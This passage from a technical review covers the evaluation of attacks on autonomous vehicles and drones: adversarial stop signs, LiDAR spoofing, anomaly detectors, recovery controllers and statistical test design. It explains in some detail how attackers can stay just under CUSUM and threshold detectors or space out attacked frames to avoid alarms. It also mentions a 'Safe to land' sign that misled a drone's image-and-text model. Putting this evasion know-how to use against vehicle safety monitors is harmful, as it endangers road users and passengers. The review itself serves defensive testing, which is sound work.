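| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

These estimates average over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second. They also assume that success in one stretch doesn't affect the next. If an attack tends to work throughout an approach or not at all, the true chance of hiding a sign would be higher. The three runs of each combination always had the same result, which gives some reason to expect this.

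The formula also suggests that hiding a sign is harder when the car moves slowly. With a detection distance of 50 meters and a storage time of one second, a car has about 22 chances to store the sign at 5 mph, but only about three at 35 mph. An attack that works in 90% of one-second stretches would hide the sign 9% of the time at 5 mph and 71% of the time at 35 mph. The low success rate on the parking roof could therefore understate the risk at normal speeds.

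Memory also only partly explains why the attacks failed. The one car without memory resisted all six altered stop signs, while the car that failed to display two of them had memory. Differences between the cars' detectors must have mattered too, but the researchers could not inspect the detectors.

### LiDAR attacks at 60 and 5 kilometers an hour

Sato and colleagues ran two kinds of driving test. In the faster one, a person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof toward a pedestrian standing 2 meters to the side of the lane. The car made four runs at each speed, from 10 to 60 kilometers an hour. Roadside equipment sent laser pulses at the LiDAR from up to 110 meters away to hide the pedestrian. The researchers tested one LiDAR against a basic version of the attack, and another, which tries to recognize its own pulses, against an adapted version.

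The table gives the share of measurements in which the detector missed the pedestrian. The attack columns are for 60 kilometers an hour.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, basic attack | Hesai AT128, no attack | Hesai AT128, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
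| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

At this speed, the car needs about 20 meters to brake, not counting reaction time. The basic attack on the Livox sensor hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was that close, although the detector found the same pedestrian reliably without an attack. The sample is small, but this is strong evidence about the detector. The car covers 10 meters in 0.6 seconds, so if the LiDAR completes ten scans a second, four runs give about 24 scans in each row, and 96% would mean that the attack failed in one scan.

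The adapted attack is harder to judge. It had no visible effect between 20 and 30 meters, where the detector missed the pedestrian in about half the scans with or without it. Sato and colleagues attribute this to occasional failures to synchronize with the sensor, but an attack that worked in even half the scans should have raised the miss rate to about 75%. Whether a car could stop in time would probably depend on how its tracker handled the few detections just before the braking point.

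In the slower tests, software controlled the vehicle. Sato and colleagues used a PIXKIT, a development vehicle for automated driving, with an older type of LiDAR and the open-source driving software Autoware.ai. The vehicle started 40 meters from the attack equipment and drove toward an inflatable car the size of an SUV. Without an attack, it stopped 7 meters short. Under attack, at a maximum of 5 kilometers an hour, it failed to detect the inflatable car and hit it.

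In another test, the laser added a false wall to the scan. The vehicle, traveling at up to 15 kilometers an hour, stopped in front of the wall and stayed there while the attack continued. The paper does not give the number of runs, so these outcomes are evidence that the failures can happen, but not of how often they do.

Sato and colleagues consider a similar crash at high speed very likely. This inference is reasonable, but it combines results from tests with different sensors and detectors. The faster tests used trained neural networks, while the PIXKIT used a fixed method to group nearby laser points into objects. A full system might also have cameras or radar that could still detect the obstacle.

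Low speed makes it easier for the attacker to aim but harder to cause a crash. A vehicle moving at 5 kilometers an hour can stop within about 20 centimeters if it brakes hard, so the attack has to keep the obstacle hidden almost until contact. At 60 kilometers an hour, the attack can fail for the last 20 meters and still cause a crash.

The results are also weak evidence about hills, bends or sensors whose timing the attacker cannot predict. The equipment followed the vehicle only from side to side, so it needed a flat, straight road and a LiDAR at a known height. At 100 meters, a small aiming error can put the beam several meters off target. The false wall required a sensor with a predictable scan pattern, and many newer LiDARs vary their timing.

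### Research vehicles and commercial ones

These experiments differ too much to show whether commercial cars resist attack better than research vehicles. The LiDAR attack targeted the only sensor that the research vehicle used to detect obstacles, and the researchers knew which model it was. The sign attacks on commercial cars used fixed patterns made for other detectors, and when a car missed a sign, the only effect was a missing symbol on its dashboard. No study here tried the same attack on both kinds of vehicle.

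Open software lets researchers see why a vehicle failed. On the PIXKIT, they could check that the laser points had disappeared from the scan and that the software had switched from following an obstacle to driving forward. With a commercial car, they could see only the display. But a research vehicle may lack a manufacturer's added protections, such as other sensors or checks for implausible data.

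Commercial tests can miss protections too. The signs on the parking roof were temporary, so no map could have contained them. This rules out maps as the reason most attacks failed. However, the two attacks that succeeded might have failed against permanent stop signs on the car's map, if its software uses the map to help recognize signs.

There is little information about how manufacturers have responded. Wang and colleagues reported their findings to all four manufacturers and agreed not to reveal exactly which cars they had tested. This protects the companies, but owners cannot tell whether their car is affected, and other researchers cannot repeat the test on the same model. Sato and colleagues informed companies that use LiDAR in highly automated cars, and acknowledge that robotaxis may have their own protections. These disclosures do not show whether the companies fixed the weaknesses,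 and a public retest of the same systems would be more informative.

### What approval rules require

UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, requires manufacturers to assess the risks to each vehicle type and test their security measures before approval. The approval authority or its technical service must also run sample tests on a vehicle to check that the documented measures are in place. The regulation lists interference with sensors as a threat, but sets no standard attack, speed, number of runs or pass mark for testing it. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires that cyberattacks do not impair the system and accepts compliance with Regulation 155 as proof. Its own track tests cover ordinary hazards, such as a blocked lane or a car cutting in. The UN has also drawn up broader rules for automated driving systems, based on a safety case that the manufacturer must support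 with evidence, including track and road tests. Under Regulations 155 and 157, whether a manufacturer tests a moving car against an altered sign or a false laser signal depends largely on its own risk assessment and on what the authority chooses to sample.

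## How are detection and recovery measured while the system keeps moving?

A vehicle that detects an attack may still be able to avoid harm, but it keeps moving while it responds. Testers therefore measure the detection delay (the time from the start of an attack to the alarm), whether the vehicle then reaches a safe state, and how long that takes. Many of these methods come from research on drones and industrial plants, where engineers can use physical laws to predict what a sensor should report.

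### Comparing a sensor with a prediction

A drone's software can predict the drone's next position from its last one and the commands sent to its motors. If the sensor then reports yₖ at step k and the prediction was ŷₖ, the gap between them is called the residual:

rₖ = yₖ − ŷₖ

The simplest test raises an alarm whenever the residual is larger than a threshold. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, call this a stateless test because it ignores earlier steps, and found that the vast majority of previous work used it. A cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) also takes past residuals into account:

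Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − δ)

The sum S starts at zero, and the test raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. The allowance δ is slightly larger than the average residual in normal operation, so ordinary errors do not build up.

Suppose δ is 0.1 meters, τ is 1 meter and the system takes 20 measurements a second. The detection delay then depends heavily on the size of the residual that the attack causes:

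| Residual at every step | Added to S per step | Alarm | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 1.1 m | Step 1 | 0.05 s |
| 0.3 m | 0.2 m | Step 6 | 0.3 s |
| 0.15 m | 0.05 m | Step 21 | 1.05 s |
| 0.11 m | 0.01 m | Step 101 | 5.05 s |
| 0.1 m | 0 | Never | – |

A stateless test with a threshold of 0.5 meters would detect only the first of these attacks. An average detection delay means little unless the tester also states how large the attacks were.

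An attacker who knows δ can keep the residual at exactly 0.1 meters and never cause a CUSUM alarm. If each prediction starts from the last reported position, the reported position can drift away from the true one by 0.1 meters per step, or 2 meters per second. Against the stateless test, the same attacker could add 0.5 meters per step, or 10 meters per second, also without an alarm.

### Measuring what an undetected attacker can do

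Urbina and colleagues tested both methods on a room-sized water treatment plant. The plant keeps the water's pH near 7 by turning an acid pump on above 7.05 and off below 6.95. When the researchers faked a high pH reading, both methods raised an alarm. When they kept the pump running while its reported status was off, only CUSUM raised one. CUSUM also detected several random attacks, so a conventional evaluation would have given it a detection rate of 100%.

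The researchers then assumed an attacker who knows the physical model, the test and its threshold. This attacker designs a new attack for each threshold and stays just below it, so every detector has a detection rate of zero. A detection rate of 100% or zero doesn't help an engineer choose between detectors.

Urbina and colleagues measure how far an undetected attacker can push the system per unit of time, and plot this against the expected time between false alarms. A lower detection threshold limits the attacker more but causes more false alarms. One detector is better than another if it limits the attacker more for the same expected time between false alarms.

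In the pH test, the attacker tried to push the pH below 5, where the acid damages the plant's filters and pipes. An undetected attacker needed more than five minutes with the most detailed model of the plant, but less than three with two simpler models. Better predictions limit how much an attacker can falsify the data without being detected, even when the alarm rule stays the same.

In another experiment, the attacker made a tank's water level appear to rise more slowly than it really did. The tank overflows if the true level is more than 0.3 meters above the reported one when the plant closes the inlet. With the stateless test, preventing an overflow required a threshold so low that it caused many false alarms. CUSUM prevented it with an expected 170 minutes between false alarms. That figure is rough because it comes from eight hours of normal operation, which would contain only about three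 false alarms.

Measuring false alarms and measuring the damage from undetected attacks require different kinds of test. Records from a working plant give the most realistic false-alarm times, but researchers cannot attack the plant to measure the damage. A simulation allows any attack but gives less reliable false-alarm times. A physical testbed falls between the two. For example, Urbina and colleagues could not test undetected attacks on their testbed's pumps, because switching the pumps on and off rapidly would have damaged them.

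Slow attacks are also a problem for drones. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) simulated false satellite positions that drifted by up to 1 centimeter per second. After 400 seconds, the reported positions were 3.6 meters from the true ones. The defense gave some drones a trusted position reference, and the others measured their distances to those drones. This kept the average error at 0.45 meters for drones with a reference and 0.56 meters for the others. In a 30-second test, the drift would have reached at most 30 centimeters, which is less than the error that remained with the defense.

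### The recovery deadline

An early alarm is useful only if there is still time to act on it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations*, give recovery a deadline, which is the earliest time at which the system could reach an unsafe state. Counting from the start of the attack, the condition is

detection delay + computing time + maneuver time ≤ time until the system could become unsafe

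One recovery method stores recent sensor readings and commands. After an alarm, it discards the readings that may be false and estimates the vehicle's present state by applying the recorded commands to a model of the vehicle, starting from the last trustworthy state. It then calculates which states the vehicle could reach in each of the next few steps. The deadline for recovery is the first step at which one of those states is unsafe. Finally, it searches for a series of commands that brings the vehicle to a target state by the deadline while avoiding unsafe states.

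The stored history has to be longer than the detection delay. In the CUSUM example above, a residual of 0.11 meters causes an alarm only after five seconds. If the system keeps three seconds of history, all of it was recorded during the attack, so it has no trusted state to return to.

In one simulation, a vehicle steered by turning its left and right wheels at different speeds, with a new command every 20 milliseconds. The attack started at 4.0 seconds and the alarm came at 5.6. The method calculated a deadline three steps, or 60 milliseconds, after the alarm and needed 0.74 milliseconds to compute the recovery. Detection took up 1.6 of the 1.66 seconds between the start of the attack and the deadline, so a faster detector could have saved far more time than a faster recovery algorithm.

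However, the researchers set the alarm time themselves, as is common in recovery studies. The result therefore shows what the method can do after a 1.6-second delay, but not whether a real detector would be that fast.

Computing time matters more for complex machines. For a simulated drone with 12 state variables, the calculation took 6 to 11 milliseconds, up to 55% of the time between commands. A computer half as fast would sometimes not finish before the next command was due. The safety guarantee also requires that recovery begin immediately after detection, that the system have a good estimate of when the attack began, and that the model's error stay within a known limit.

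### Recovery tests on drones and vehicles

There is much less research on recovery than on detection. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found 30 relevant papers from 2014 to 2023. It defines recovery as returning a system from outside its target states to one of them. The definition doesn't require the system to stay there, so a drone that passes through its target height and keeps falling could count as recovered. A stricter test would also require the drone to stay at that height for a set time.

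Some recovery methods keep the normal controller and replace the false sensor data with predictions from "virtual sensors". Others switch to a separate recovery controller. *Fast Attack Recovery for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Burbano and colleagues, 2024) compared both on a simulated drone, a simulated car and a small real vehicle. The attacks were designed to make the drone land and to steer the other two into the opposite lane. In each case, the alarm came 1.5 seconds after the attack began. A car at 50 kilometers an hour travels 21 meters in that time.

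A recovery succeeded if the drone ended within 20 centimeters of its original height of 10 meters, or if the car or small vehicle ended up on the shoulder of the road:

| Method | Simulated drone | Simulated car | Small real vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual sensors | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Earlier recovery controller | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| New recovery controller | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| New controller, with data from unaffected sensors | 100% | 100% | 100% |

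The new controller chooses the commands most likely to bring the vehicle to its target. The earlier controller requires a guaranteed solution and found none for the real vehicle, which left the attacker in control. The last row depends on a detector that can identify which sensors are still trustworthy, which is harder than detecting that something is wrong.

The averages in the paper suggest about ten runs per condition, so 80% is only a rough estimate. On the real vehicle, the new controller needed about 30 steps of 100 milliseconds, or three seconds, to reach the shoulder. Its calculations took less than 9 milliseconds per step. The virtual sensors would have ranked first on recovery time alone, at 26 steps, but they finished sooner because they wrongly indicated that the vehicle had reached the shoulder when it was in the middle of the lane.

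The choice of target also matters when one car follows another. *TRACER* (2026), a study of recovery for adaptive cruise control, notes that restoring a car's speed does not restore its distance from the car ahead. If an attack makes a car travel 2 meters per second too fast for three seconds, the gap shrinks by 6 meters and remains that much too short once the speeds match again. A test that measures only speed would count this as a full recovery.

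Other studies distinguish failed missions from crashes. *ARMOR* (2025) tested a learned drone controller against five kinds of physical attack and reports an average success rate of 88% with no crashes. The ordinary learned controller crashed under false GPS signals. For a delivery company, a mission that fails safely is a nuisance, but a crash could injure someone.

*Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) studied a fault rather than an attack, but it gives unusually complete figures. A line-following vehicle recovered in 103 of the 119 cases where it lost the line (86.6%, 95% confidence interval 79% to 92%). The median recovery time was 3.26 seconds, but a tenth of recoveries took longer than 7.27 seconds. If these times cover only the successful cases, the vehicle recovered within 3.26 seconds in only 43% of all cases. A success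 rate that ignores recovery time can therefore make a system look much safer than it is.

Most of these results also assume that the alarm works. *MDRC* (2026), a recovery method for traffic lights with corrupted sensors, leaves out the detector so that detection errors do not affect the result. This is a sensible way to study recovery, but the success rate of the whole defense will be lower than for recovery alone. If a detector raises the alarm in time in 90% of attacks and recovery then succeeds in 80% of those, the defense works in 72% of attacks. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) connects detection and recovery by treating alerts as uncertain evidence about which sensors to trust. So far, its tests have used only a simulated pole balanced on a moving cart.

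### Simplex and its trusted backup

Many recovery systems build on a design called Simplex. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it as a safe way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine, and a simpler one that engineers can verify is safe serves as the backup. A monitor triggers the switch to the backup using a rule that engineers have to design for each system.

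The monitor has to switch while the backup can still keep the system safe. For a system with linear dynamics, Lu and colleagues describe this limit with a region

R = {x : xᵀPx < 1}

Here x is the state of the system, for example its position and speed relative to their targets, and P is a matrix that engineers calculate for the backup. The backup steadily reduces the quantity xᵀPx, which behaves like energy. If the backup takes over while the state is inside R, the state never leaves R.

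Suppose a car is driving toward an obstacle at 15 meters per second, and its backup controller starts to brake 0.1 seconds after the monitor switches to it. If engineers can guarantee a deceleration of 6 m/s², the monitor has to switch at least 20 meters before the obstacle. If they can guarantee only 3.4 m/s², it has to switch at about 35 meters, even though the main controller might have handled the situation well.

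*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a system meant to reduce such unnecessary switches. It chooses among several backups and calculates the safe region for the current situation while the robot is running. The system stayed safe under injected faults, which is only indirect evidence about attacks.

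*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that Simplex limits when the main controller may act. Simplex does not verify the controller itself, so the design is attractive for neural networks, which are too complex to verify fully.

The protection depends on which components the attacker can reach. Lu and colleagues note that researchers in an early use of Simplex against attacks assumed that only the main controller was vulnerable and that the sensors remained correct. A sensor attack breaks this assumption. If an attacker makes an obstacle 20 meters away appear to be 40 meters away, the monitor will not switch to the backup, which would not brake in time even if it took over. Interfuser's safety controller may have had this weakness in the blur tests.

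A tester should alter the data before they reach either the main controller or the backup. Altering only the main controller's copy assumes that the backup has its own trusted sensor. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex design to perception, where a learned component and a safety component work together. The case for Simplex depends on the two having different weaknesses, so that one attack is less likely to mislead both.

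### A camera monitor with a perfect score

Predicting the next camera image is much harder than predicting the water level in a tank, so camera monitors usually look for inconsistencies or learn what attacked images look like. Sahu and colleagues' detector does both. It compares overlapping views from three cameras and checks the current images against the previous ones. It then labels the current images as clean or as showing one of the three attacks from their driving tests: blur, false objects or colored strips.

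They trained it on 11,210 samples from one simulated route and tested it on 4,450 from another, of which 1,780 were clean. It labeled every test sample correctly. On a workstation graphics card, it took 0.16 milliseconds per sample, compared with 0.26 for CyberDet, the most accurate of the other detectors they tested. Frames are 50 milliseconds apart, so the monitor would hardly slow the car's processing. But the detection delay includes more than this computing time. It also includes taking the image, transferring it and waiting for any further frames that the alarm rule requires.

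The perfect score covers only the three types of attack the detector was trained on. Sahu and colleagues also tried a method that looks for unusual images without being trained on attacks. It partly separated blurred images from clean ones, but images with false objects or colored strips looked much like clean ones. The trained detector might therefore miss a new and subtle attack. Training it on two of the attacks and testing it on the third would be a simple check.

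Sahu and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not know about the detector. They argue that an attack designed to evade it would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, which would be hard to produce amid background noise. This argument is plausible for the blur and the colored strips, but much less convincing for the false objects, because that attacker changes the pixels directly.

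Lopez Pellicer and colleagues propose scoring defenses on real-time capability, adaptability to new threats, interpretability and resource use. This detector is fast and small, but its adaptability is largely untested.

### From error rates to alarms per hour

A false-alarm rate that looks small on a test set can be intolerable in a car. At 20 frames a second, a monitor makes 72,000 decisions an hour. If it flags 0.1% of clean frames, it raises 72 false alarms an hour, or one every 50 seconds. CyberDet was 98.1% accurate overall in the same test but flagged 2.5% of the clean samples, which would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour at that frame rate.

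A detector that makes no errors on n independent clean samples could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 1,780 samples, this limit is 0.17%, or about 120 false alarms an hour.

The samples are probably not independent, since Sahu and colleagues collected them one second apart on a single route. All the class sizes in the test set are also multiples of 890, so the 1,780 clean samples may come from only 890 separate moments, or 15 minutes of driving. The upper limit would then be about 240 false alarms an hour.

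False alarms are better counted per hour of driving than per frame. If a monitor runs for three hours without a false alarm, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about one per hour. To show at the same confidence level that false alarms occur less than once in 100 hours, a tester would need about 300 hours without any. Those hours should include rain, low sun and dirty lenses, which can make unaltered images look attacked.

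Waiting for several flagged frames in a row reduces false alarms, but it lets an attacker avoid detection by spacing out the attacked frames. Suppose a monitor flags 0.1% of clean frames, independently of each other, and the car reacts only to three flagged frames in a row. False alarms would then occur about once in 14,000 hours. But this rule would miss an attack on every 4th or every 11th frame, and blur on every 11th frame made Transfuser hit two vehicles.

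An alarm that triggers on any three flagged frames within two seconds would detect both of these attacks. It would give a false alarm about once in 19 hours if errors were independent, and more often if glare or rain affected several frames in a row. With an attack on every 11th frame, the third flagged frame comes 1.1 seconds after the first, and a car at 50 kilometers an hour travels 15 meters in that time. A tester should measure detection delay with the same alarm rule that produced the false-alarm figure, since either is easy to improve by making the other worse.

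### When is it safe to stop?

A car needs a safe fallback after an alarm. Sahu and colleagues suggest a backup controller that parks the car, but leave it to future work. Their results therefore do not show how many of the collisions in their driving tests the detector would have prevented.

Stopping is a good fallback on a quiet street, where an unnecessary stop delays the car by a few seconds, but in a highway lane the car behind may not stop in time. Zhang, Burbano and colleagues therefore chose the shoulder as the target, but their method needs an unoccupied shoulder and a good enough estimate of the car's position to reach it.

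The decision also depends on how often alarms are real. If attacks occur once in 1,000 hours and false alarms once in 10 hours, there are 100 false alarms for every real one. Stopping at every alarm is then worthwhile only if stopping during an attack prevents at least 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop causes. A milder first response, such as slowing down and increasing the distance to the car ahead, could make false alarms much less harmful.

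A recovery system should also cope with false alarms. Zhang, Burbano and colleagues tested this by triggering recovery without an attack. With the new controller, the drone always returned to its proper height, and simpler simulated systems reached their targets in 97% of cases. They did not report this test for the two road vehicles, which a false alarm would send to the shoulder unnecessarily.

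An attacker may want to trigger a drone's fallback, such as an emergency landing. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) cites the Iranian government's claim that it used a cyberattack to force a US surveillance drone to land in Iran. A drone that landed at every alarm would help an attacker with that goal. The paper's recovery method instead returns the drone to its original height, using predictions in place of the false altitude readings. These predictions become less accurate over time, so the drone cannot rely on them indefinitely.

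A safe landing place may also become unsafe during a flight, as when people fill an empty rooftop. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues propose having a model that understands images and text choose a landing place from the drone's camera view and a separate program check the choice, but they had not yet evaluated the full system. An attacker can also exploit the camera view. In the tests described earlier, a sign reading "Safe to land" was enough to send a simulated drone to a debris-covered roof. Tests of the fallback should therefore include attacks on it.

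If a car stops at every alarm, an attacker can stop it with any disturbance that the monitor recognizes. A more sensitive monitor may make the car safer against hidden attacks but easier to stop with obvious ones. Testers can measure this by counting forced stops as successful attacks and recording where the car stopped, how long it stayed and whether other vehicles could avoid it. Counting only traffic violations would miss the problem, as it did when Transfuser got stuck after 3 meters with no violations.

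Tests should also cover the return to normal driving. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues list deciding when an attack has ended, and when to ask a person for help, among the unsolved problems. If a car waits one minute after each alarm before driving on, an attacker who repeats a one-second disturbance every minute can keep it stopped. If it drives on at once, it may be using corrupted data, since some false obstacles in the thermal-camera tests lasted for minutes after the attack. A test that ends when the car stops would miss both failures, so the tester should keep recording until the car is driving normally again.

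## How many runs, and which attacks, make a result believable?

Closed-loop results vary from run to run, even when the tester changes nothing. Some or all of the difference between one clean drive and one attacked drive may therefore not come from the attack. Repeating both drives shows how much the results vary by chance, but not whether a better attack exists.

### Why identical tests end differently

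Driving software consists of many programs that exchange messages, and the timing of those messages varies slightly from run to run. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in Baidu's Apollo. Apollo's planner always computes the same path from the same inputs, but small timing differences change which messages it has received when it starts to plan. In one scenario, Apollo's car stopped safely behind a vehicle waiting at a red light in 16 of 20 runs. In the other four, it cut in front of the vehicle and hit it. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a similar problem with a mobile robot.

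The simulator adds variation of its own, and even synchronous mode does not guarantee identical runs. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) ran six scenarios 1,000 times each in CARLA's synchronous mode, with vehicles that followed fixed paths. The standard deviation of positions between runs reached 59 centimeters in the worst case, after a vehicle hit a pedestrian. It stayed below 1 centimeter in all six scenarios when the researchers kept the computer's load at 75% or less and ignored everything after a collision.

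Computing an attack on the same machine as the simulator raises the machine's load, and that alone may make attacked runs vary more than clean ones.

Large deviations can also be rare. In early tests by Chance and colleagues, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three differed by more than about 10 centimeters. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 100 runs would have a 74% chance of seeing no large deviation.

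When a trained model is driving and the traffic reacts to it, a difference of a few centimeters can change the outcome. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran TransFuser++, a successor to Transfuser, ten times on each of Bench2Drive's 220 routes. On 96 routes (43.6%), the number of infractions differed between runs. One of these routes had six different outcomes in ten runs. In some runs, another vehicle pulled ahead before cutting in and caused a severe crash. In others, it cut in while still behind, and the tested car could continue after a milder collision.

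Most of the variation was in driving too slowly and in collisions with other vehicles, while red-light and stop-sign violations hardly varied. Osikowicz and colleagues also tested MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, where outcomes varied in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios. Those tests used a different driving model and simpler scenes, so the simulator may not be the only reason for the difference.

Changing the simulator can change whether a system passes a test. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), a lane-keeping model passed a test on one road in the Udacity simulator but failed on the same road in Donkey and BeamNG.

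### Reading a table of irregular scores

The driving tests of Sahu and colleagues show that single runs are hard to interpret. They measured driving scores with colored strips added to the camera images. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74.24.

| Strips added | Transfuser: mild | Transfuser: medium | Transfuser: severe | Interfuser: mild | Interfuser: medium | Interfuser: severe |
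|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 12.96 | 69.89 | 0.26 | 70 | 100 | 60 |
| Every 4th step | 12.96 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 42 | 12.6 |
| Every 11th step | 60 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 60 | 70 | 100 |

Severe strips on every 4th step did not harm Transfuser, but the same strips on every 11th step reduced its score to 21.6. That score matches three collisions with vehicles (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The less frequent attack may have happened to alter the images at worse moments, or the traffic may have developed differently. We cannot tell which from one route with no reported repeats.

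Sahu and colleagues acknowledge some randomness in the simulation, so they scored infractions and route completion rather than comparing exact paths. This scoring removes path differences of a few centimeters, but not the collisions they can cause. Vehicle collisions were among the least repeatable outcomes for TransFuser++.

Interfuser scored 100 under three of the nine strip settings, well above its clean score. It ran out of time in its clean drive but finished the route in 16 of 18 attacked drives across all three types of attack. The attacks may have made it less cautious, or the clean drive may have been unusually slow. One of the two unfinished attacked drives also ran out of time, within about 5 meters of where the clean drive did, so something there may hold the car up in some runs. If so, a second clean drive might have scored 100, and several attacks that seemed to help would look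 harmless or harmful.

The evidence that the blur attack lowers scores is much stronger. For both agents, the score fell each time the blur became more frequent. If blur had no effect, the chance of the clean score and the three attacked scores appearing in this order would be 1 in 24 for one agent and 1 in 576 for both. Even allowing for blur being one of three attacks, this pattern is unlikely to be luck.

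The study tested two agents, each under 18 attack settings and a clean baseline, for a total of 38 drives. Running each combination ten times would have required 380 drives.

### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose an attack makes the car fail with probability p in each run. The chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

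p_upper = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

In the stop-sign study by Wang and colleagues, the bound of 26% applies to the ten violation-free runs at each speed. Combining the three speeds gives 30 runs and a bound of 9.5%, but only if the runs are comparable. A car at 35 mph needs about twice the braking distance of a car at 25 mph. If the true violation rate were 26% at 35 mph and zero at the two lower speeds, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no violations in all 30 runs.

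The bound also covers only what varied between the runs, which in this study was the car's starting position and the random choice of which detections to delete. A thousand more such runs would not show the effect of rain or a differently printed sign.

When some runs fail, a confidence interval gives the range of true failure rates that fit the result. Five failures in ten runs fit any rate from about 19% to 81%, while 50 in 100 narrow the range to about 40% to 60%. An attack that succeeds in three of ten runs may therefore be as effective as one that succeeds in five of ten.

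### Frames, runs and routes

A drive produces thousands of frames, but they are not thousands of independent tests. If the car drifts left in one frame, it will almost certainly still be left of center in the next. For m frames per run and a correlation ρ between frames of the same run, N frames in total are worth only

N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. Ten runs of 500 frames give 5,000 frames, but with ρ = 0.5 they are worth about 20.

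Sahu and colleagues report Transfuser's distance from the lane center without an attack as 0.23 ± 0.26 meters. The 0.26 measures how much the distance varied within one drive, not how much the average would change from one drive to another. A reader needs to know the variation between drives to judge whether an attack made a difference. Gu and colleagues make a similar point about timing tests of shared servers, treating the complete run as the independent unit.

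Repeating one route many times gives a precise result for that route only. Suppose average scores differ between routes with a standard deviation of 20 points, and repeated runs of the same route differ with a standard deviation of 10. A tester can afford 50 drives:

| Plan | Standard error of the average score |
|---|---|
| 1 route, 50 runs | 20.0 points |
| 10 routes, 5 runs each | 6.5 points |
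| 50 routes, 1 run each | 3.2 points |

More routes give a better estimate of average performance, but without repeated runs on each route, the tester cannot tell whether a bad score on one of them came from the attack or from chance. Ten routes with five runs each would be a sensible compromise.

Pairing makes the same number of drives more informative. The tester runs each route once with the attack and once without, using the same random seed, the number that determines the simulator's random choices, such as where other vehicles start. The tester then analyzes the difference within each pair. If single scores have a standard deviation of σ and the two scores in a pair have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the difference is

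σ · √(2 · (1 − ρ))

If scores have a standard deviation of σ = 20 points, the difference between two unrelated runs has a standard deviation of about 28 points. For paired runs with a correlation of ρ = 0.75, it is about 14 points, so the paired test needs a quarter as many runs for the same precision.

CARLA does not repeat exactly even with a shared seed, and the traffic in the two runs will diverge further once the attack changes how the car drives, so the correlation between their scores may be low. Testers can measure it by also running pairs of clean drives with the same seed. If two clean drives often differ by 30 points, a 30-point loss under attack in a single pair is weak evidence that the attack caused the loss.

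### The average attack and the worst one

More runs of a fixed attack give a better estimate of the harm that this attack does. An attacker, however, can choose among many attacks. Let H(a, s) be the harm from attack a in situation s, which includes the traffic and all other chance events, and let E mean the average over situations. A tester may want to know any of three quantities:

- the average harm of one given attack: E[H(a, s)]
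- the harm of the best attack chosen in advance: maxₐ E[H(a, s)]
- the harm from an attacker who sees each situation and then chooses: E[maxₐ H(a, s)]

Suppose attack A causes a crash only when a pedestrian crosses, and attack B only when the car ahead brakes. If exactly one of these happens in each drive, with equal probability, either attack alone causes a crash in half of all drives, but an attacker who can watch the road and switch between them always causes one. A loudspeaker or laser lets an attacker respond to the road in this way, while a printed sign has to be chosen in advance. Tests that attack on a fixed schedule, such as every 4th or every 11th step, don't cover attackers who can adapt.

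The redesigned stop-sign attacks show how far a fixed attack can understate the danger. Wang and colleagues made two changes to the FTE attack on YOLOv5, first separately and then together. At 35 mph, the car ran the sign in this many of ten runs:

| Version of the attack | Violations |
|---|---|
| Original | 0 |
| Sign sizes matched to a real approach | 3 |
| Sizes limited to the critical range | 4 |
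| Both changes | 10 |

Chance could explain the difference between zero and three (p = 0.21 in a two-sided exact test), but not the difference between zero and ten. A tester who had run only the original attack would have reported that the car was safe.

A search can also fail because of how the researcher set it up, even when the setup seems more thorough. When Wang and colleagues optimized another attack, RP2, for sign sizes of 30 to 100 pixels, the detector missed the simulated sign in 70.5% of frames on average. Widening the range to 30 to 416 pixels lowered the average miss rate to 51.9%. Between 10 and 15 meters from the sign, the miss rate fell from 68.3% to zero.

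### What a search budget buys

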